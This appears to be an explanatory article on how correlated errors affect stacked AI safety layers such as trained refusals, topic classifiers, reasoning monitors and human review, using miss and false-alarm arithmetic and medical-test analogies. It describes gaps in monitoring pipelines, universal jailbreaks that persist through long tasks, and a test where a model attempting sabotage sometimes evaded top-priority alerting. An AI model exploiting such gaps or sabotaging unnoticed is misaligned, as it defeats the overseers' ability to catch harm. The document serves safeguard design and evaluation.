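# How correlated errors help or hurt stacked AI safety layers

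## What are stacked safety layers, and what does it mean for their errors to be correlated?

Defence in depth means guarding against a hazard with several safeguards, one behind another, so that harm follows only if more than one of them fails. Nuclear engineers have used the term for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), written by its advisers, traces the idea through the agency's guidance back to 1988. It repeats the official wording, which describes "consecutive and independent levels of protection" that would all have to fail before people or the environment came to harm. AI developers have adopted both the practice and the name. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's precautions under the heading "Defense in depth across the model lifecycle".

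The nuclear definition includes the word "independent", but stacking several safeguards around an AI model does not show that they are independent.

### One request and four safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a typical stack. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rates the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Suppose a user asks it for working code to break into a particular company's mail server and disguises the request as homework for a security course.

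The first layer is the model itself, which OpenAI trains to refuse requests like this one, though the homework story might work. The company calls refusal "only one layer of our safety stack". Next, a fast classifier checks whether the conversation involves either of two dangerous subjects, cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. If it does, it goes to a slower monitor, a second model that reasons about which category of the company's threat list the response falls into, if any, and blocks high-risk responses. Last, if an account crosses set risk thresholds, OpenAI may escalate it for deeper automated review and, in certain cases, for review by a person. Human review comes late, so suspending an account stops the user from requesting more code but doesn't remove what they already have.

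Most people picture stacked defences as slices of Swiss cheese. *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, used this comparison for the defences of a hospital or a power station. Some slices are engineered (alarms, automatic shutdowns), some are people, and some are procedures. Every slice has holes, which, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and the hazard passes through. For the mail-server request, the holes include the model dropping its refusal when given the homework story, a classifier mislabelling the conversation as ordinary coursework, and similar failures in the other layers.

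Reason described mishaps as falling into recurrent patterns and traced many of the holes to latent conditions, such as understaffing or a badly designed procedure, which sit in a system for years. One such condition can open holes in several slices at once. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) retold the model less carefully, with holes that open and close at random and line up by chance.

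The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns in its patient-safety glossary entry, *Swiss Cheese Model*, that the picture may suggest the holes are independent when they are not. Its example is surgery on the wrong side of the body, which three checks guard against: labels on the X-ray, a mark the surgeon makes on the patient's skin when they first meet, and a last look at the records in the operating room. An emergency can defeat all three checks because the technologist hurries and hangs the film backwards, the patient is unconscious when the surgeon arrives, and nobody has time to look at the records. The homework story could similarly defeat a chatbot's safeguards, since the model that should refuse and the monitor that should block are both language models reading much the same text.

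### Layers, misses and false alarms

A *layer* is any stage, machine or human, that can flag an item, block it or let it pass. The item may be a user's message, a model's reply or an action an AI agent is about to take. A model's trained refusal is therefore a layer, even though it sits inside the model it protects, and so is a person who reviews accounts.

Layers make two kinds of error: *misses*, where they fail to flag a harmful item, and *false alarms*, where they flag a harmless one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users to expect some false alarms, which may slow, pause or stop legitimate activity, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

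Misses and false alarms need separate rates because a miss rate is a share of the harmful items and a false-alarm rate is a share of the harmless ones. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested Astra's biology safeguards for OpenAI, found that the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Its miss rate was therefore 17.1% and its false-alarm rate was 4.7%. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a miss rate of 33.8% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, so Astra's miss rate was about half as high and its false-alarm rate more than four times as high.

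The *joint miss rate* of two or more layers is the share of harmful items that all of them miss. The usual case for stacking depends on this rate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) summarizes that case as "if one detector misses, another may catch".

To define correlated errors, suppose that every layer gives a verdict on every item. Real stacks often work differently. For instance, OpenAI's monitor processes only what the classifier passes to it, and some safeguards alter a prompt before it reaches the next safeguard. But a tester can still collect both layers' verdicts on the same items, even where the deployed system would not, and check whether the layers tend to fail on the same ones.

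### A thousand harmful items

Take 1,000 harmful items and two layers, each of which misses 100 of them. How many get past both?

How many items get past both layers depends on more than the two miss rates. If the layers' errors are *independent*, the second layer is as likely to miss an item the first layer missed as any other item. It misses a tenth of all items, so it misses a tenth of the first layer's 100 misses, and 10 items get past both. The combined miss rate is therefore a tenth of a tenth, or a hundredth. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) identifies this multiplication argument as the standard justification for stacking the gates that check an AI agent's actions.

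Suppose instead that 40 items get past both layers. If the second layer is a copy of the first, it misses exactly what the first missed, and all 100 get through.

| Of 1,000 harmful items | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers miss | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Only the first misses | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Only the second misses | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Both layers catch | 810 | 840 | 900 |
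| Correlation of the misses | 0 | about 0.33 | 1 |

In all three columns, each layer has 100 misses and 900 catches. A tester who measures each layer's miss rate separately therefore cannot tell which column describes the stack, even though the joint miss rate differs tenfold between the first and last columns.

The bottom row measures the difference using the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two columns of ones and zeros. Each layer has a column, with a 1 for every harmful item it misses and a 0 for every one it catches. The coefficient measures *error correlation*, which is how far two layers' errors coincide beyond what independence predicts. It is 0 when the errors are independent, positive when the misses coincide more often than that, and negative when they coincide less often.

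For two layers with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and error correlation $r$, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the joint miss rate as an exact identity:

$$\text{joint miss rate} = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the joint miss rate from the multiplication argument, and the second corrects for shared errors. When both miss rates are 0.1, the formula becomes $0.01 + 0.09r$. Forty joint misses in a thousand is a rate of 0.04, so $r = 0.03/0.09$, or about 0.33. If the layers never missed the same item, the joint miss rate would be zero and $r$ would be about −0.11, the lowest value these miss rates allow.

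The table also shows how many of the first layer's 100 misses the second layer catches. It catches 90 if the errors are independent, 60 in the middle column, and none if it is an identical copy of the first. The same arithmetic applies to pairs of diagnostic tests in medicine. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when one test depends positively on the other, the second is less sensitive among people the first has cleared. A less sensitive second layer is still useful, since in the middle column it cuts the misses from 100 to 40. But anyone who multiplied the two miss rates would have expected only 10 misses, because that calculation assumes independent errors.

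Yang's data include a pair much like the one in the middle column. Two language models, acting as judges of an AI agent's proposed actions, each missed 10.5% of 560 actions they should have stopped, counting a referral to a human as a catch. Multiplying those rates predicts that both would miss 1.1%, or about six actions. Both actually missed 29, or 5.2%, which is a correlation of about 0.43 by the formula. Multiplication worked better when Yang paired one of these judges with a set of fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text. Both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the predicted 1.4%.

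Even a correlation of 0.33, which sounds mild, can greatly increase the number of harmful items that both layers miss, and the increase is proportionally larger when each layer misses less often. In the table, this correlation raises the joint misses fourfold. If each layer instead missed 1 in 100 harmful items, the same correlation would make the joint miss rate 34 times what it would be if the errors were independent. Of 100,000 harmful items, about 340 would get past both layers, whereas multiplying their miss rates would give 10.

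The highest possible value of $r$ can also be below 1. A layer's *blind spot* is the set of harmful items it misses. If one layer misses 100 of 1,000 harmful items and another misses 50, they overlap most when the smaller blind spot lies wholly inside the larger. Even then, the correlation is only about 0.69. Yang therefore reports each raw correlation alongside its ratio to the highest value that the pair's miss rates permit.

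### Agreement is not shared error

The table covers only harmful items. How often the two layers agree on a mix of harmful and harmless items is a different measure.

Suppose we add 1,000 harmless items to the 1,000 harmful ones. Each layer wrongly flags 100 of the harmless items, and the layers' errors are independent within each group. Each layer now flags 1,000 of the 2,000 items, 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. If the two layers' flags were independent, both would flag about 500 of the same items. They actually both flag 820, of which 810 are harmful and 10 are harmless. The correlation between their verdicts is therefore 0.64, even though the correlation between their errors is zero.

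Almost all of that agreement comes from the layers being right together, since harmful items tend to set off both and harmless items tend to set off neither. The correlation between verdicts is therefore a misleading measure of shared errors, and it rises as the layers become more accurate. With error rates of 1% instead of 10%, and errors still independent, the verdicts correlate at 0.96. The verdicts of two perfect layers would have a correlation of 1, even though neither layer ever failed.

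Recording errors instead of verdicts helps, but it does not make it safe to pool harmful and harmless items. Suppose that both layers miss 30% of harmful items and raise false alarms on 1% of harmless ones, again independently within each half. In the mixed pile their errors correlate at about 0.16, only because both layers err more often on harmful items. The remedy is to compute separate correlations for the items that are actually harmful and those that are actually harmless.

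Medical statisticians routinely do this. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, define the dependence between two tests given the patient's true disease status, with one correlation for people with the disease and another for people without it. Yang does the same for AI agents, counting misses only among the 560 actions that should be blocked and false alarms only among the 379 that should be allowed. A further 180 actions, which called for a warning, are in neither count.

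The correlation between two layers' misses need not match the correlation between their false alarms. Both layers could miss the same hacking requests disguised as homework, while one raises false alarms on chemistry lessons and the other on violent fiction. A single pooled figure would combine a strong correlation in misses with a weak or negative one in false alarms, and would not accurately describe either.

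Shared errors can help a stack as well as hurt it, which leaves open what a designer should want the two correlations to be. When should the layers around an AI system fail on the same items, and when should they fail on different ones? Do the safeguards that developers stack, and their published arguments for stacking them, fit the answer?

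## At which stages is one catch enough, and at which must every stage work?

Two layers in sequence can work in opposite ways, depending on what the later one checks. If it checks whatever the earlier layer let pass, the pipeline follows the *any-flag rule* and stops a harmful item when at least one layer flags it. If it checks only what the earlier layer flagged, the pipeline follows the *all-flag rule* and stops a harmful item only when both layers flag it. Layers connected in this second way form an *escalation chain*. Whether shared errors help or hurt depends on which rule applies, and many real pipelines use both.

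### How to read a pipeline

Four steps bring out the logic of most pipelines:

1. Name the harmful outcome precisely.
2. For each stage, work out what happens if that stage alone fails.
3. If no single failure leads to the harm, suppose that one stage has already failed and go through the others again.
4. Write down what stops the harm, with AND where several stages must all work and OR where any one of them will do.

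When a user asks for code to break into a company's mail server, the harmful outcome is that they receive working code. Three of OpenAI's layers act before that happens: the trained refusal, the fast topic classifier, and the slower reasoning monitor, which checks only what the classifier sends it.

If the refusal alone fails, the reasoning monitor blocks the code. If the topic classifier or the reasoning monitor alone fails, the model still refuses. No single failure causes the harm, so it is tempting to conclude that any one of the three layers is enough. But suppose the refusal has already failed. A miss by the topic classifier now lets the code out, because the reasoning monitor never receives the conversation. A miss by the reasoning monitor lets it out too. So the logic is:

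$$\text{stopped} = \text{refusal OR (topic classifier AND reasoning monitor)}$$

The two layers in brackets form a *branch*, a group that counts as one layer in the wider pipeline. Neither can stop anything alone.

The same pipeline looks different to someone who lists what has to go wrong:

$$\text{harm} = \text{refusal misses AND (classifier misses OR monitor misses)}$$

Describing misses instead of catches turns every OR into an AND and every AND into an OR, which is why people use "disjunctive" in opposite senses. An engineer thinking about catches calls the any-flag rule disjunctive, since one layer's catch is enough. A risk analyst thinking about accidents may call the same rule conjunctive, since an accident requires every layer to fail. Both uses are correct, but the two can easily misunderstand each other. From here on, both words describe catching, so the any-flag rule is disjunctive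 and the all-flag rule is conjunctive.

Defining the harm precisely can also change whether one catch is enough. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single response getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If the harm is a finished weapon and the attacker needs fifty answers to build it, all fifty have to get through, so one catch may be enough, particularly if the attacker then loses the account.

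How much repeated checks help during a long task depends on whether one trick can get past all of them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a test of a *universal jailbreak*, a disguise that works on many different requests, on a benchmark of hacking tasks that take hundreds of tool calls. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks. In the first round of testing with the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and further fixes brought that to zero. But the UK AI Security Institute found other universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and some of them worked throughout long tasks such as developing exploits. Repeated checks do little to stop an attacker who has a jailbreak like that.

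### The usual stages, one by one

The table applies the procedure to common stages. The harm in each row is one harmful answer or action getting through, except for bans and appeals, which concern what an account can do next.

| Stage | What a failure there does | What catching harm requires |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The model writes the harmful answer, but a later layer can still block it | One catch is enough |
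| Input classifier that blocks | The request reaches the model, which can still refuse | One catch is enough |
| Output classifier that blocks | The answer goes out, unless an earlier layer stopped the request | One catch is enough |
| Cheap monitor followed by a costly one | A miss by either lets the item past the pair | Both must work, and the pair forms one branch |
| Human confirmation of flags | The person clears an item that the monitor rightly flagged | Monitor and person must both work |
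| Random audit | The item gets through, as it would have without the audit | One catch is enough, but only for sampled items |
| Account ban | The user keeps the account and can try again | Detection, review and ban must all work |
| Appeal | A reviewer restores a rightly banned account | The ban and the appeal decision must both be right |
| Detection, alert, decision, shutdown | The harmful action continues | All four must work |

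Whether one catch is enough depends on how the safeguards are connected, not on what kind they are. An input classifier that blocks requests can stop a harmful one even if every other safeguard would miss it. If the same classifier only decides which requests a more compute-intensive monitor reads, the two catch a harmful request only if the classifier passes it on and the monitor recognizes it.

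People are the clearest case. Suppose a monitor flags 900 of 1,000 harmful items, and a reviewer recognises nine in ten of the harmful items they look at. If the reviewer's job is to confirm flags, the pipeline stops 810 items. If the reviewer instead audits a random 5% of what the monitor let pass, the monitor's 900 catches stand, and the reviewer sees about five of the 100 misses and recognises four or five of them. Confirming flags can only reduce the number of harmful items that the pipeline stops, and auditing can only increase it. (The example assumes that the reviewer is equally good at both jobs, although a reviewer who sees the machine's verdict may lean on it.)

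Confirmation can still be worthwhile because it is meant to clear harmless items, which stay blocked only if the monitor and the reviewer both get them wrong. An appeal protects innocent users in the same way, since they stay banned only if the original decision and the appeal both go against them.

The audit in this example adds only four or five catches in a thousand, but it can be much more useful against a long attack. If an attacker needs 50 requests that all slip past the monitor, a 5% audit has about a 92% chance of sampling at least one of them. The reviewer still has to recognise it, and somebody has to act before the attacker has finished.

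A ban is also more closely tied to the other layers than its row shows. OpenAI can respond to a risky account by moving it to a stricter setting, in which the model refuses a wider range of requests. If the chain that detects and reviews accounts overlooks an attacker, the refusal layer stays at its looser setting and is more likely to miss that attacker's next request.

The sequence in the last row is the easiest to break because every step must work. If each of its four steps works 90% of the time on the cases that reach it, the whole sequence works about 66% of the time. OpenAI monitors the agents it uses internally for signs of misalignment and pages people who can stop a workload. The monitoring system ranks the issues it detects and pages the security team only for those with top priority. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper sibling of Astra, could carry out sabotage unnoticed,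 the model sometimes avoided a top-priority ranking. A monitor built for the test setting, with access to everything the model did, caught nearly every attempt. Detection and alerting are therefore separate steps, since a system can detect sabotage but rank it too low to page the security team.

### What happens when nobody answers

A person asked for a decision may say yes, say no, or not respond. Designers have to choose what the pipeline does when the person doesn't respond, and that choice changes the pipeline's logic.

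Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful actions and sends them to a reviewer, who answers in time for 70% of them and judges 90% of those correctly. If an action goes ahead unless the reviewer objects, the pipeline stops about 57 of the 100, because the reviewer must both answer in time and judge correctly. If the action waits until the reviewer approves it, the pipeline stops about 84, because a flagged action stays blocked when the reviewer doesn't answer in time and goes ahead only if the reviewer approves it by mistake.

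Treating a reviewer's silence as "wait" rather than "go ahead" blocks more harmless work. Of 100 harmless actions that the monitor wrongly flags, the same reviewer leaves 37 blocked if silence means "wait" and 7 if it means "go ahead".

OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra shows how much the default can vary within one product. It reads the agent's reasoning and actions as the agent works, checking for problems such as unauthorised data transfers or destructive changes. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before continuing. The pause holds until the user lifts it, so harm can occur only if the monitor misses the action or the user wrongly approves it. In the API, the interface for software developers, the task stops and no reviewer can approve it to continue, so the monitor's flag is enough to block the action.

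Some API requests, however, carry no lasting conversation identifier, so OpenAI can alert the customer about them but cannot pause the conversation automatically. The agent then keeps running unless the monitor raises an alert and someone at the customer's company reads it and stops the agent. OpenAI doesn't run this monitor at all on one older API that doesn't let the model reason and use tools at the same time.

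In every version, the monitor also has to intervene in time. The agent doesn't wait for the monitor, and OpenAI warns that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. A late catch may still prevent most of the harm from a long campaign of unauthorised access, but to prevent the deletion of a database, the monitor has to flag the agent's plan before the agent carries it out.

Whether the user should act as a reviewer also depends on the harm. User review makes sense when an agent has exceeded its instructions, but not against misuse, because the user is then the attacker and would be approving their own attack.

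### A cascade with two thresholds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pipeline that combines both rules. It checks users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks.

The cheap part is a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the internal activations Gemini produces anyway as it processes a prompt. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge the same prompt. The expensive part is a language model with written instructions for spotting attacks. The two work together like this:

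1. The probe gives the prompt a score.
2. If the score is at or below a lower threshold, the cascade passes the prompt as harmless.
3. If the score is at or above an upper threshold, the cascade flags the prompt.
4. If the score lies in between, the language model decides.

In symbols, with $s$ for the probe's score and $t_0$ and $t_1$ for the lower and upper thresholds:

$$\text{flagged} = (s \ge t_1)\ \text{OR}\ (s > t_0\ \text{AND language model flags})$$

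The upper threshold creates an any-flag rule, because a high probe score is enough to flag a prompt without the language model's agreement. The lower threshold creates an all-flag rule, because the language model can catch a prompt only if the probe scored it above that threshold. If the upper threshold is set too high for any score to reach, the cascade becomes an escalation chain, in which the probe can't flag a prompt by itself and can only pass it to the language model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ also puts a screen that uses little compute before a check that uses more. If the lower threshold is instead set so low that no score falls below it, the probe can't clear any prompts, so a flag from either the probe or the language model is enough.

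A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, made fewer errors than the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that cost only about a fiftieth as much as having Flash judge every prompt made fewer errors than Flash alone. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, apparently because the probe was more accurate than Flash on the prompts it classified with high confidence.

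There are two reasons to be cautious about the ranking. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap. Also, "error" is a weighted average that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. That weighting is reasonable for a service where attacks are rare, but it makes the average a poor measure of misses alone.

The placement of the thresholds matters because the probe and Flash do better on different kinds of attack. On attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, the probe alone missed 42% and Flash alone missed 21%. On a set of published jailbreaks, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. In the cascade, a disguised attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches Flash, even if Flash would have caught it, and a jailbreak that scores above the upper threshold is flagged even if Flash would have missed it. Flash can catch only those of the probe's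 misses that score between the thresholds, and their number can't be calculated from the two miss rates.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

The monitor in the mail-server example is an escalation chain, but it has become easier to enter. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used a single topic classifier to decide whether a conversation involved cybersecurity and should go to the reasoning monitor. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added topic classifiers that read the model's activations, while keeping an updated version of the older kind. A flag from any of them now sends the conversation on, and Astra's monitor works the same way:

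$$\text{blocked} = \text{(activation classifier OR older classifier) AND reasoning monitor}$$

The extra classifiers give the chain more chances to detect a dangerous subject, but they don't help when the reasoning monitor receives a conversation and misjudges it. If we include the refusal, harmful code gets past the topic classifiers only after three failures (the refusal and both kinds of classifier), but it still gets past the reasoning monitor after two (the refusal and the monitor).

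For higher-risk uses, a classifier also monitors the model's activations while it is writing. If the classifier finds signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output to the user, and a separate check decides whether to block it or resume. The classifier and the check must both work for this stage to block harmful content, but because the output is paused, a slow check delays the answer instead of letting it through.

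OpenAI reported the GPT-5.6 monitor's *recall*, the share of harmful items it flags (100% minus the miss rate). On deliberately difficult examples, the whole monitor had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not report separate recall figures for the topic classifiers and the reasoning monitor.

A chain can't flag a larger share of examples than any of its stages does. This one flagged 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples, so the topic classifiers together must have flagged at least 80.6%, and the reasoning monitor must have flagged at least 80.6% of what they sent on. The topic classifiers may have caught everything while the reasoning monitor missed 19.4%, or the reverse, or each may have caught about 90%. A developer would need to know which, since better topic classifiers wouldn't fix a reasoning monitor with poor judgement.

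### When recalls multiply

If a developer did publish both recalls, it would be natural to multiply them. That works under one condition:

$$P(\text{both flag}) = P(\text{first flags}) \times P(\text{second flags} \mid \text{first flagged})$$

The last term is a *conditional recall*, meaning the second layer's recall on the harmful items that the first layer flagged. This can differ from the second layer's recall when it runs on everything.

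Suppose two layers are chained so that the second sees only the conversations the first flags, and each layer, tested separately on the same 1,000 harmful conversations, flags 900. Multiplying the two recalls gives 81% for the chain. But if both layers miss the same 100 conversations, the chain catches 900, and if they miss entirely different ones, it catches 800. The separate tests therefore show only that the chain's recall is between 80% and 90%. To measure it, a tester has to run the second layer on the 900 conversations that the first layer flagged and count how many it also flags.

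In *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024) show how much can depend on this condition. They model a software repair system in which a classifier picks out vulnerable code, a second program tries to fix it, and a classifier checks the result. They multiply the classifier's recall by itself, assuming that the classifier recognises a failed repair exactly as often as it recognises untouched vulnerable code.

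If a classifier with 90% recall checks 1,000 vulnerable pieces of code, it flags 900. A repair program that fixes half of these leaves 450 still vulnerable. If the classifier's recall is also 90% in the final check, it flags 405 of those and passes 45 as fixed. But we can't infer its recall on repaired code from the original 90%. If the repair program barely changed the code, the classifier may well flag all 450 again. If the changes hid the flaw without removing it, the classifier could pass far more than 45.

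Under the any-flag rule, the relevant conditional recall is a layer's recall on the items that the other layer missed, which can be roughly estimated from OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6. For cybersecurity, OpenAI reported a recall of 80.6% overall, 74.9% for prompts and 79.8% for the model's answers. The overall figure is higher than the other two, so it can't be their average. It probably counts an item as caught if the monitor flagged either the prompt or the answer, though OpenAI doesn't say so. If that is right, and all three figures cover the same items, the answer check missed 20.2% of the items, and adding the prompt check recovered only 0.8 percentage points. The prompt check therefore caught about three quarters of all harmful items, but only about 4% of those that the answer check had missed. For biology, the same calculation gives about 50%, compared with a recall of 87.7% on all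 items.

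## Why does the same correlation help one arrangement and hurt the other?

When two layers tend to miss the same harmful items, the second layer catches a smaller share than usual of the harmful items that the first one missed. It also catches a larger share than usual of those that the first one flagged, as *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* points out for medical tests. The correlation therefore hurts an any-flag pair, which relies on the second layer to catch what the first one missed, but helps an escalation chain, which relies on the second layer to confirm the first one's correct flags.

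### One overlap sets both miss rates

A derivation gives the size of both effects. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the two layers' columns of ones and zeros, where 1 marks a miss. Their averages are the miss rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their variances are $p_1(1-p_1)$ and $p_2(1-p_2)$. The product $X_1X_2$ is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, $q$.

The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is $q-p_1p_2$. It also equals the correlation, $r$, times the two standard deviations. Setting the two expressions equal gives the formula behind the thousand-item example:

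$$q=p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

A harmful item gets past an any-flag pair only if both layers miss it, which happens at rate $q$. It gets past an all-flag pair if either layer misses it. Adding the two miss rates counts the items that both layers miss twice, so we have to subtract them once:

$$\text{any-flag miss rate}=q \qquad\qquad \text{all-flag miss rate}=p_1+p_2-q$$

These two rates always add up to $p_1+p_2$. Whatever correlation adds to one arrangement's miss rate, it takes from the other's.

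*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) works through an example based on a network intrusion detection system. A language model first sorts traffic into broad categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, and then identifies the specific attack. The system succeeds only if both stages are right. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the two stages' errors had an average correlation of 0.298. The results below assume that each stage fails on 5% of items.

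| Of 10,000 harmful items | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.298 |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers miss | 25 | 167 |
| Only the first misses | 475 | 333 |
| Only the second misses | 475 | 333 |
| Both layers catch | 9,025 | 9,167 |
| Get past an any-flag pair | 25 | 167 |
| Get past an all-flag pair | 975 | 833 |

Each layer misses 500 items in both columns, so the two layers always make 1,000 misses in total. Correlation concentrates those misses on fewer items, so more items are missed by both layers and more are caught by both. An any-flag pair therefore lets more items through, because it fails only when both layers miss. An all-flag pair stops more items, because it needs both layers to catch them. In the right-hand column, the second layer catches only 67% of the items that the first one missed, but 96.5% of those that the first one caught. With independent errors, both figures would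 be 95%.

Li's average correlation of 0.298 isn't typical of either dataset. The average was 0.013 on one and 0.583 on the other. If each stage had a 5% miss rate, an any-flag pair would miss about 1.2 times as often as it would with independent errors at a correlation of 0.013, and 12 times as often at 0.583. Li also never ran the two stages as an any-flag pair, so that half of the comparison is calculated rather than measured.

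### Equal changes, very different proportions

In the table, correlation adds 142 failures to the any-flag pair and removes 142 from the all-flag pair. This multiplies the any-flag pair's failures by 6.7 but cuts the all-flag pair's by only about 15%.

The proportions differ because the starting points do. An any-flag pair with independent errors fails only when two unlikely things coincide, so its miss rate is tiny and almost any addition looks large beside it. An all-flag pair fails whenever one unlikely thing happens, and there are two chances for that. When both layers have the same miss rate $p$, the miss rates relative to independence are:

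$$\text{any-flag: } 1+r\,\frac{1-p}{p} \qquad\qquad \text{all-flag: } 1-r\,\frac{1-p}{2-p}$$

As the layers become more accurate, the any-flag ratio grows without limit, while the all-flag ratio approaches $1-r/2$. If each layer missed 1% of harmful items instead of 5%, a correlation of 0.298 would still lower the all-flag miss rate by only about 15%.

The all-flag pair's miss rate, $p_1+p_2-q$, also has a lower limit. Since $q$ can't exceed the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the pair's miss rate can't fall below the larger, so no correlation can make a chain miss less often than its weakest stage.

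Suppose a classifier misses 2% of harmful items and passes what it flags to a monitor that misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the chain misses 11.8%. If the monitor would also miss every item the classifier misses, the chain misses 10%, the lowest rate that correlation can produce. Halving the monitor's miss rate would lower the chain's to 6.9% even with independent errors. A developer whose chain misses too many harmful items should therefore usually improve the weakest stage before worrying about correlation.

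If the same two layers instead follow the any-flag rule, correlation alone can increase their joint miss rate tenfold, from 0.2% of harmful items with independent errors to 2% with nested blind spots. In the nested case, the less accurate layer catches nothing that the other misses.

### False alarms reverse both preferences

An escalation chain is meant to clear harmless items that the first layer wrongly flagged. An identical second layer would clear none of them, so the chain would do no better than one layer alone, even though the reasoning so far implies that two identical layers would be perfect.

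Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the two layers' false-alarm rates and $g$ the share of harmless items that both flag. An any-flag pair raises a false alarm if either layer does, at rate $f_1+f_2-g$. An all-flag pair raises one only if both do, at rate $g$. These are the formulas for misses with the two rules swapped, so for given $f_1$ and $f_2$, a designer who wants fewer false alarms would prefer a larger $g$ in an any-flag pair and a smaller $g$ in an all-flag pair.

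| | Misses on harmful items | False alarms on harmless items |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag rule | $q$: better if the layers miss different items | $f_1+f_2-g$: better if they wrongly flag the same items |
| All-flag rule | $p_1+p_2-q$: better if the layers miss the same items | $g$: better if they wrongly flag different items |

The results in this table are well known in medical statistics. Fanshawe and colleagues state all four in terms of sensitivity (the share of sick patients that a test detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears). The veterinary paper *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which evaluates tests for a bowel disease of sheep, also contains the formula for each cell.

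Fanshawe and colleagues also give real data for every cell. Patients with symptoms took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten of them had cancer, and 1,299 did not. The first test missed one cancer and raised 129 false alarms, while the second missed two and raised 111. The next table compares the results under each rule with what independent errors would have produced.

| | Cancers missed, of 10 | False alarms, of 1,299 |
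|---|---|---|
| Any-flag rule | 1 (0.2 if independent) | 177 (229 if independent) |
| All-flag rule | 2 (2.8 if independent) | 63 (11 if independent) |

The two tests' errors were positively correlated in both groups of patients, at 0.667 for those with cancer and 0.479 for the rest. Each rule therefore did better in one column and worse in the other than it would have if the errors were independent. Correlation doesn't change the total in either column. The false alarms in the right-hand column add up to 240 (129 plus 111) either way.

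Ten cancers are far too few to establish a correlation, but they do show how one can be misread. The second test missed the one patient that the first had missed, plus another, so 0.667 was the highest correlation that their miss rates allowed. A value below 1 therefore doesn't mean that the tests' misses were partly independent. Repeating the test caught no extra cancers and added 48 false alarms.

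Under either rule, positive correlation in both misses and false alarms reduces one type of error and increases the other. An any-flag pair does best when its layers miss different harmful inputs but raise false alarms on the same harmless ones, and an all-flag pair does best in the opposite case. Both cases are mathematically possible because the correlation between misses can differ from the correlation between false alarms.

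In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) found some evidence that the correlation between tests can differ between infected and uninfected people. They compared nine rapid antibody tests for COVID-19, two at a time. Among infected people, both tests in a pair came back positive 1.42 times as often as independence would predict, on average. Among uninfected people, both came back negative 0.99 times as often as predicted.

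The first figure is large enough to matter. Suppose two tests each detect 60% of infections. If they were independent, requiring both to be positive would detect 36% of infections, and accepting either would detect 84%. With a factor of 1.42, those rates would be 51% and 69%. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how often both tests were right, which a few shared errors barely change. The tests wrongly flagged at most about 5% of uninfected people, so even if two tests had raised identical false alarms, the factor could hardly have exceeded 1.05.

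### Bounds when the correlation is unknown

Developers often know each layer's miss rate but not how far the misses overlap. They can still work out limits on the joint miss rate:

$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2-1)\;\le\; q\;\le\;\min(p_1,p_2)$$

The overlap reaches its upper limit when one blind spot lies inside the other. The lower limit is zero unless the two miss rates total more than 100%, in which case some overlap is unavoidable. For instance, if a strong jailbreak makes one layer miss 60% of harmful requests and another miss 70%, at least 30% get past both, however different the layers are.

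If two layers each miss 5%, an any-flag pair could miss between 0% and 5%, and an all-flag pair could miss between 5% and 10%. A developer who doesn't know the correlation therefore knows the all-flag pair's miss rate to within a factor of two, but can't tell whether a second any-flag layer would catch everything the first one misses or none of it.

Böttcher and colleagues give the bounds for any number of tests, known as the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. In terms of misses, a stack of $n$ layers has these limits:

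$$\text{any-flag: from } \max\!\Big(0,\;\sum p_i-(n-1)\Big) \text{ to } \min(p_i)$$

$$\text{all-flag: from } \max(p_i) \text{ to } \min\!\Big(1,\;\sum p_i\Big)$$

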